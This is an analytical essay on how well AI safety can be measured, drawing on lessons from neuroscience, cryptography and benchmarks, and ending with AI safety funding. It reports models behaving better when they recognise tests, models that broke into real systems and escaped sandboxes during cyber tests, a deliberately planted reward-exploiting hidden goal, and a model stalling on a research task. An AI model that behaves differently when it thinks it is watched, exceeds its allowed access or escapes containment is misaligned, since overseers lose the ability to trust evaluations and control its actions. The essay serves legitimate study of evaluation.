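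Neuroscientists often sort neurons into types by their connections. When researchers applied such a method to part of the chip, it produced several types of transistor, although the chip has only one physical type. The groups did reflect something real, since one contained transistors that store information, but they did not show how the processor works.

Neuroscientists also study what an animal can no longer do after it loses part of its brain. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. In 1,565 cases it made no difference, and in 1,560 none of the games would start. The remaining 385 transistors mattered for some games and not others. Each transistor does a small part of some basic operation, such as adding two numbers, that one game may need when another doesn't, but it would be natural to conclude from these results that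 the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors.

Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods then available would not be enough to understand the brain, even with unlimited data. A method that fails on a chip could still work on a brain, but in most respects the chip should have been easier to study, because it behaves the same way every time, has few kinds of parts and lets the experimenter change anything. Jonas and Kording do accept that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had run a program that repeated one operation rather than a whole game.

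They recommend trying a method on a complicated man-made system before trusting it on a natural one, because researchers can check the results against the man-made system's known design. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) had already expected new techniques from molecular biology to move the bottleneck in neuroscience from obtaining data to interpreting it.

#### From wiring to activity

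The maps have since become much larger. In October 2024 the international FlyWire group published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Software traced the cells and people corrected its mistakes. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. Its researchers had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same piece of brain while the mouse watched videos, so others can compare what the cells did with how they connect.

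Some recent work does predict activity from wiring. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a computer model of part of the fly's visual system. They took its connections from a wiring map and trained it to detect motion by adjusting unknown quantities, such as the strength of each type of connection. They did not train it on recordings from real neurons, yet its activity matched the findings of 26 earlier studies. In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated nearly the whole fly brain with very simple model neurons. They used the simulation to predict which neurons take part when a fly tastes sugar and begins to feed, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions tested.

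These results weaken the case against mapping first, because neither model could have existed without a map. But both models also needed information that the map lacked. Lappalainen's team had to assume that the circuit's job was to detect motion, an idea that came from decades of earlier research on flies. Shiu's team needed to know which chemical each neuron uses, to tell whether its signals excite or inhibit. The wiring map became much more useful once researchers combined it with a hypothesis about what the circuit was for.

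### Cryptography put definitions first

Cryptographers design ways to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. Modern cryptography made its great advance by defining its goal precisely, without any new instrument or dataset. Before 1982, according to Rogaway's *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004), people proposed schemes, other people attacked them, and the only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had failed to break it. Then Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, two students at Berkeley, defined what an encryption scheme has to achieve and proved that a particular scheme achieved it, given an assumption about number theory.

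Working schemes such as RSA predated the definition by several years, and Rogaway warns that his short history simplifies the contributions of others. But the definition changed how cryptographers worked. By 2004, about half the papers at the leading conferences followed the same pattern of definition, scheme and proof, and the approach had produced methods that web browsers use.

#### What "secure" means

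RSA is a public-key scheme. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can easily decrypt it. The scheme uses a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse without secret information. A function that is hard to reverse in general may still be easy to reverse for certain messages, or may give away part of a message. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, compared such schemes to covering your face with a handkerchief, because your mother will still recognise you and strangers can still see your height and hair colour.

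The definition in *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) rules out both. It requires that an eavesdropper who sees an encrypted message can efficiently work out nothing about the original that they couldn't have worked out without it. Suppose 80% of a bank's messages mean "pay" and the rest mean "refuse". Someone who always guesses "pay" will be right 80% of the time without seeing the encrypted messages. The encryption is secure if no practical program that sees them can do noticeably better than 80%, and if seeing them gives no noticeable advantage in guessing any other property of the messages.

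Public-key schemes fail this test if they always encrypt a message the same way. The eavesdropper can encrypt the word "pay" with the public key and see whether the result matches the intercepted text. Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random, so that each message has many possible encrypted forms.

Their scheme encrypts one binary digit at a time. In a toy version, the public key is the pair of numbers 21 and 5. To send a 1, you pick a random number that shares no factor with 21, square it and keep the remainder after dividing by 21, which is always 1, 4 or 16. To send a 0, you do the same, then multiply the result by 5 and again keep the remainder, which gives 5, 17 or 20. The receiver knows that 21 is 3 × 7 and only has to divide the number received by 3. A remainder of 1 means the digit was 1, and a remainder of 2 means it was 0.

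Anyone can find the factors of 21, but a real key uses a number hundreds of digits long. The scheme assumes that nobody can quickly tell the two groups of numbers apart without knowing the factors. Goldwasser and Micali proved that anyone who could break the scheme could also tell the two groups apart.

#### Why averages say little about an opponent

A benchmark score is an average over a set of cases, but an attacker doesn't pick cases at random. Goldwasser and Micali point out that a function might be hard to reverse for typical numbers but easy for numbers that represent English sentences, which are the ones people send.

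An adaptive attacker, who learns from each attempt, makes the average still less useful. Suppose a filter blocks 9,999 out of every 10,000 harmful messages in a test. An attacker who tries 10,000 different messages, each with a 0.01% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If one gets through, the attacker can keep sending it, and the filter will fail every time until somebody changes it.

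Cryptographers put this kind of attacker into their definitions. In the standard definition for block ciphers, which encrypt data in blocks of fixed size, an attacking program can ask for the encryption of any block it likes and can choose each request after seeing the earlier answers. The answers come either from the real cipher or from a random scrambling of all possible blocks, and the program has to say which. Rogaway measures its success by its advantage:

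advantage = Pr(it answers "real" when the cipher is real) − Pr(it answers "real" when the scrambling is random)

where Pr means probability. A program that only guesses has an advantage of zero. For a good cipher, every practical program has an advantage close to zero, including programs that nobody has written yet.

A fixed set of tests can't establish that. The digits of pi, for example, pass the usual statistical tests of randomness, but a program that recognises them can predict every digit that follows. The definition still uses probabilities, but they come from random choices the attacker doesn't control, such as the choice of secret key. Intrusion detection also faces adaptive opponents, and tests of AI models may too, if the models can recognise when they are being tested.

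#### Proofs and their assumptions

A proof of this kind shows that a scheme is secure as long as a certain mathematical problem is hard, but nobody has proved that the problems cryptographers rely on are hard. Researchers can only try to solve them. They can prove that a scheme is weak by breaking it, but if they fail, they may just not have tried hard enough.

Cryptographers have built shared infrastructure for such attempts. NIST, the US standards agency that also ran the speech tests, invites designs for new standards and publishes them so that experts everywhere can attack them. These contests have no answer key, so experts estimate a scheme's strength from the best known attack, and the estimate falls whenever someone finds a better one. Some designs have failed completely. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier contest, could be broken in an hour on a laptop.

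AI has recently made the attacks much stronger. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's model Claude took 60 hours to find a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The attack roughly halved the effective length of HAWK's keys. For a small version of the scheme, the expected number of steps needed to find the key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. No product used HAWK, and the contest is meant to find such weaknesses before a scheme is adopted.

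Claude also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first the model wouldn't work on the problem because it considered improvement impossible, and a researcher had to keep telling it to look for new ideas. An attack can therefore remain unknown because nobody has seriously tried to find it. Claude found the improvement in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone could run it against a small version of HAWK and see whether it found the key.

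In November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice problems, which underlie several new "post-quantum" standards. These standards are meant to resist large quantum computers, which, if built, could break much of the public-key encryption now in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on the structured lattices in those standards. The number of steps the attack needs grows much more slowly with lattice size than experts had expected. At the sizes now in use, however, it would take well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than older attacks need. CIRG also mentions separate attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems that many computer scientists had believed.

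The next findings concerned systems already in use. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption at once. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agency did not name the affected systems, and that it and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses, which had always been there, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies are keeping their methods secret.

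The earlier proofs depend on assumptions, so they stay valid even if an assumption fails, but they are then no longer useful for the scheme that relied on it. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the undisclosed weaknesses affect an assumption behind a proof or a scheme that was never proved secure. In either case, engineers can still use the definition of secure encryption to judge a replacement.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in a cryptographic scheme should come from its having survived rigorous scrutiny rather than from the absence of attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Readers can judge how much scrutiny a scheme has survived only if they also hear about failed attacks. CIRG therefore asks AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort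 they put into each. This would reduce survivorship bias in the evidence about ciphers.

#### How definitions steer a field

Definitions can narrow research much as benchmarks do. Early definitions in cryptography were asymptotic, meaning they described what happens as keys grow without limit. Rogaway thinks this encouraged elegant but inefficient schemes and put off engineers, who had to choose a specific key length. Theorists and engineers went to separate conferences and ignored each other. He and Mihir Bellare promoted definitions that measure an attacker's chance of success for a given amount of effort, and more practical research followed. The lattice attack shows why the difference matters, because it is a major asymptotic result but no practical threat at present.

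Rogaway also holds that the main measure of a definition's worth is how many people and papers use it. The testbed KDD Cup 99 is a reason to doubt this, because it would have scored very well by that standard despite its flaws.

Unlike most scientists, cryptographers build the systems they study, so they could decide what properties they wanted and then look for a design that provided them. Climate scientists can't do this with clouds, which they have to study as they are. AI developers are somewhere in between. They can specify how a model should behave, but they train it rather than design its internal workings, and they have no proof that the result meets the specification.

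### When measuring first seems to work

The most important condition seems to be that somebody can recognise a right answer without relying on the instrument being tested. Speech, genomics and protein prediction met this condition, while climate science met it only for the past. Where no answer exists, researchers can sometimes build a system whose answer is known, as engineers had unintentionally done for Jonas and Kording.

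Measuring first also helps more when the thing measured is close to the thing people want. Many biologists wanted to know the shapes of proteins, so a prediction that scored well was useful in itself. A wiring map is several steps from an explanation of behaviour, and a genome sequence is several steps from a treatment. Measuring first can still be right in such cases, but the funder should expect to wait and to pay for the remaining steps.

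Somebody has to keep supplying new test material and retiring the old. The speech programme and CASP did this, while the intrusion data stayed the same for decades. ImageNet's fixed test set is a partial exception, because most of the progress on it turned out to be real.

A shared test also needs methods that can almost pass it. CASP met all the other conditions from the start, but success still took more than 20 years, so those conditions are a poor guide to how soon success will come. During a long wait, a funder has to support both the test and the people working on ideas that don't yet do well on it.

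Finally, measuring first works best when the subject doesn't react to the test. A protein folds the same way whether or not anyone measures it. An attacker looks for whatever the test left out, so a good average score may be weak evidence about the worst case. Cryptographers dealt with this by defining what an attacker may do and what counts as a break, then inviting the strongest attackers they could find to try. They still can't prove their assumptions, but they know what kind of evidence would refute them.

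## How well AI safety can measure today

A program can check whether an AI model has solved a programming task, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a model would deceive its users. AI safety researchers therefore have fairly good tests of what models can do and much weaker tests of what they tend to do. Models are also starting to become too capable for even the better tests to measure.

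### The instruments in use

Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model has to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag. The designers know what the flag is, so a program can check the answer at once. Developers and governments use these tests to judge how much a model could help a criminal.

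Tests of behavioural tendencies measure what a model does when it has a choice. Anthropic runs an automated behavioural audit using two AI models. One, the investigator, puts the model under test into situations where it might misbehave, and the other, the judge, scores the transcript. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, describes the version for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026. Mythos Preview got a working desktop and coding tools inside a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed off from everything else. Some scenarios started from real sessions that had led to worrying behaviour. Anthropic used both an older model and Mythos Preview itself as investigator and judge, and found no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself.

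When Anthropic audited a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, it found slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Claude Opus 5 and less than in Claude Mythos 5. The audit can rank models, but it can't show how often any of them misbehaves in ordinary use, because the investigator looks for situations likely to cause trouble.

Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave so that they can test detection methods on a known fault. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents describing quirks in the program that scores a model's answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit these quirks. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden goal. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model and could not see its internals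 or training data, did not.

This follows Jonas and Kording's advice to first try a method on a system whose design is known. But it shares a weakness with the simulated air base traffic, because a method may pick up signs of how the researchers planted the fault and then miss a fault that arose on its own.

Finally, outside evaluators examine models with the developer's cooperation. In September 2026 the nonprofit METR assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests itself during ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic did not pay for the assessment. It could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

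Anthropic has since given METR closer access, announcing in October that six METR staff could work with access similar to an employee's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers when a finding depended on something Anthropic had removed. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning. In the speech contests, by contrast, the standards bureau had every laboratory's raw output and could score it again.

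### What safety benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks, using triggers the designers chose in advance, such as a fixed list of prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new ways to cause a known kind of failure. Five cover problems that are familiar in machine learning but usually left out of safety tests, such as inputs unlike the training data. Only two look for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated.

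Fixed prompts are cheap to run and easy to compare. They suit exchanges in which the model receives one message and gives one reply. But a user can press a model over dozens of messages, and a model working as an agent may take hundreds of actions to complete one task. Yu and colleagues report that benchmarks have mostly not explored failures in tool use and multi-step reasoning.

Most of the benchmarks, 166 of them, mainly report the share of cases in which a model passed or failed. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harm, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for how they do it. A pass rate also treats all requests as equally common. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests in practice:

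estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Two of their printed results don't match their formula, so the last column below is recalculated from their refusal rates and request shares.

| Type of request | Refusal rate in the test | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
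| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The model did worst on violence and extremism in the test, but six times as many requests for sexual content as for violent or extremist content would get through. Even these estimates don't account for severity, and one harmful answer to a suicidal person may do more harm than thousands of explicit stories.

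### Whether tests of the same thing agree

Researchers can also check construct validity by comparing tests with each other. Tests of the same property should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). For example, two bathroom scales should rank a group of people in nearly the same order, and neither ranking should match the one from an eye test.

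A rank correlation measures this agreement. It is 1 if two tests put models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose researchers give many models two tests of social bias and two tests of reasoning, with these invented results:

| | Bias A | Bias B | Reasoning A | Reasoning B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bias B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
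| Reasoning A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Reasoning B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The two reasoning tests agree, with a correlation of 0.8. The two bias tests hardly agree, so they may measure different kinds of bias, or one of them may not measure bias at all. Bias B is more likely to be the one that doesn't, since it agrees far more with the reasoning tests than with the other bias test and may be a reasoning test despite its name.

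Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four where formatting problems distorted the rankings.

Benchmarks for the same capability mostly gave similar results, but benchmarks for the same safety property often didn't. For bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, the correlation between two tests of the same thing was frequently close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore make a model look better or worse on bias by choosing which test to report. The capability benchmarks instead had trouble distinguishing one capability from another, because rankings on knowledge and reasoning tests were about as similar as rankings on two reasoning tests.

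BBQ, a widely used bias test, resembles Bias B in the table. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. The correlation of BBQ's accuracy score with reasoning tests was on average 0.15 higher than with other bias tests. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies publish with a new model.

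The scoring method also affected the rankings. Some benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, some compare a written answer with a fixed one, and some use another AI model as the judge. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. When Desai and colleagues separated the benchmarks only by whether a model was the judge, sharing a subject no longer predicted agreement. This is a reason for caution about the automated behavioural audit, which the study did not include but which also depends on a judge model.

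All the benchmarks in the study use single-turn exchanges and automatic scoring, so the results may not apply to tests of agents. Low agreement between tests also doesn't prove that a test is bad. Desai and colleagues point out that a property such as bias may have several uncorrelated parts, so a model could treat men and women alike but treat ethnic groups differently. In that case the tests may be sound but measure different things under the single label "bias".

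Some safety tests did well, including over-refusal benchmarks, which check whether a model refuses harmless requests, such as a question about killing a computer process. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as the benchmarks' designers had expected. Results from one of these benchmarks, OR-Bench, agreed much more with those from other over-refusal tests than with those from any group of capability tests.

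In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that models ranked in nearly the same order on many safety benchmarks as they did on general capability. A company could then present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which Ren's team called safetywashing. The results from Desai and colleagues refine this finding. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour showed a similar pattern and were more closely related to capability tests than to each other. Refusal tests were distinct from capability, so they could avoid safetywashing, but they still disagreed with each other.

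### METR's time horizon

Most capability tests give a percentage, which is hard to interpret and stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed measuring capability in human time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

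METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an answer that a program can check. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time. A model then attempts each task six times, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

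METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *P* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 80% on a 30-minute task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

The horizon is easy to misread. It measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish a task several times faster than a person. METR times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for someone who knows the project. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon, and isn't even on every one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17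 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

#### How good the scale is

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not mean equal gains in capability, just as equal steps on an early thermometer might not have meant equal amounts of heat. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

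The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler could not rule out the second kind, because METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people.

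#### The November 2026 results

METR's original figures, reviewed in January 2026, showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has since sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written soon after the January review, had already put growth at about tenfold a year and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is also about tenfold a year.

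METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

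#### Why measurement is getting harder

METR's tasks have been getting too easy to measure what models can do. In February 2026, METR reported that even its enlarged set was almost too easy, and by May it warned that any time horizon measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In June, METR gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

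Longer tasks are expensive to time. Timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if nobody failed. The tasks also go out of date quickly. If the longest tasks in a new set are four times the best model's horizon, the horizon will reach them in two doublings, or about seven months at the present rate. Faisal reports that most human times in METR's new set are estimates, so METR has less direct evidence about the difficulty of tasks near the models' current horizon.

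Judgement is even harder to score. A program can check whether code runs, but only people can judge whether a research idea was worth pursuing, and they may disagree or need months to find out. METR's Matt Putz, whom Faisal quotes, said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR has too few of them to establish a reliable trend.

It is also unclear how far the horizon applies to ordinary work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the horizons in the companies' data were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, and the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long.

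The comparison casts more doubt on the extrapolations than on METR's measurements, since METR has always warned that its tasks are tidier than real jobs. Employees may also give a model their harder problems, or leave out information that a test would include. Still, the gap between the two sets of figures is too large to ignore, and a funder who wants to know when AI could take over AI research needs a time horizon for that kind of work.

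### Models that recognise a test

Unlike proteins, today's AI models can often tell when they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can change how a model behaves.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest large model, using tools that read some of a model's internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts, these readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives figures of 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This figure is higher partly because it counts every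 such case, whether or not the thought affected what the model did.

A model that is better at detecting tests can score better on them without behaving any better in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it detects half of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5.5%. If its successor detects 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, although both models misbehave 10% of the time in real use.

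Correcting for this requires knowing how much awareness changes behaviour, and in what direction. According to cheema, Anthropic's report contains little about either. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. On a task that allowed cheating by taking a shortcut, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and used one unusual task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

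The closest parallel to evaluation awareness is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only while they lasted. Researchers noticed the problem when they measured the cars on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas evaluation awareness can appear without any AI developer intending it, but the remedy may be similar. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary, but that oversight should depend more on releasing models in stages and watching them in use. However, UK AISI found that several of the properties that let people monitor models are also weakening, which makes this approach less reassuring.

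### Tests that did harm

Testing whether AI models can break into computers is riskier than testing speech recognition, where a misheard sentence hurt nobody. Developers run the break-in tests on simulated networks, as the organisers of the 1998 intrusion tests did, but in 2026 several of these tests reached real systems.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The same partner organisation had built all four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards of the public versions, which is normal when testing what a model can do. Anthropic judged their behaviour reckless because they discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. It then used Claude to review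 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan of its other test records had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

UK AISI had a separate incident with Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access so that the model would have the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

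Both organisations stopped some of their tests. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered its test design. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. Better configuration would have prevented the four incidents at Anthropic, but it may not always be enough. OpenAI has reported that its models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw.

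Efforts to solve one of these problems can make the other worse. A test with real tools and a real connection is harder for a model to recognise, but mistakes in it can affect strangers. Artificial tests are safer, but a model that has seen many of them may treat real surroundings as another simulation. In its published guidelines for Claude, Anthropic tries to address both problems by telling the model to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, and to assume that the consequences may be real. The incidents suggest that Anthropic's models don't yet do this reliably.

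### The case for crude tests

Many critics of these tests still want them. Yu and colleagues write that benchmarks can reveal weaknesses and have clearly helped AI develop, both as a science and in practice. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". *Against the METR graph*, a Transformer article that criticises how people use the chart, quotes this assessment. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is often sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed METR's new judgement tasks but said that much more work is needed.

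The tests have justified some of this support. METR's doubling time has held up under reanalysis, and it gave a rough measure of how fast capabilities were growing when scores on most benchmarks were too close to the maximum to show it. The behavioural audit lets developers notice when a new model is worse than the last one, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

A crude test is usually more informative when it finds a problem than when it finds none. UK AISI's 43 runs showed that Mythos 5 would sometimes act against real people without permission, and doubts about the test's design don't change that. If all 43 runs had gone well, the model might still have behaved badly in the next one, or it might have recognised the test. Some worrying results are ambiguous too. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic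 associates with a higher risk of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models had nearly reached the top of the scale and the people they were influencing were simulated.

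## In what order to fund infrastructure, science and control

AI safety funders have several times as much money as they had two years ago, and the largest of them already funds infrastructure, science and control at the same time. In practice, funders are therefore choosing which of the three should grow fastest and what evidence they should base that growth on.

### What the main funders pay for

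Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's money. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Three of Coefficient's recent grants roughly correspond to science, control and infrastructure. Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million for alignment research, which is mostly science work. Redwood Research, which helped pioneer research on control but also does science work, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks and collects data on AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years. These three grants don't show how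 Coefficient divides its funding overall.

An older count suggests that measurement once took the largest share. Longterm Wiki, citing a LessWrong analysis, reports that 68% of Open Philanthropy's recorded technical safety grants for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarking. Those grants came to only $28 million, far below the funder's own total for the year, which covers more kinds of work. The count may also be incomplete.

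*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 list of who funds the field, is the source of the table's figures for every funder except Coefficient. Many of these figures are its author's guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Main interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | All three kinds of work |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises large donors |
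| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Risks to human survival |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |

Some money may appear in more than one row, and funders often support the same groups. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of one research organisation.

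Governments spend less. The UK AI Security Institute started a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The fund has since grown to £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 teams applied and 60 won grants. Most of the funded work is science, in fields from learning theory to economics. For instance, two Stanford physicists are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what a model will learn.

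In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round of funding in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute now says on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had planned several years of work around the fund would have to look for other funding.

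Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, invited proposals in 2026 for one- to three-year grants of up to $1 million and of $1 million to $5 million. Proposals were due by 17 May, and the foundation planned to decide over the summer.

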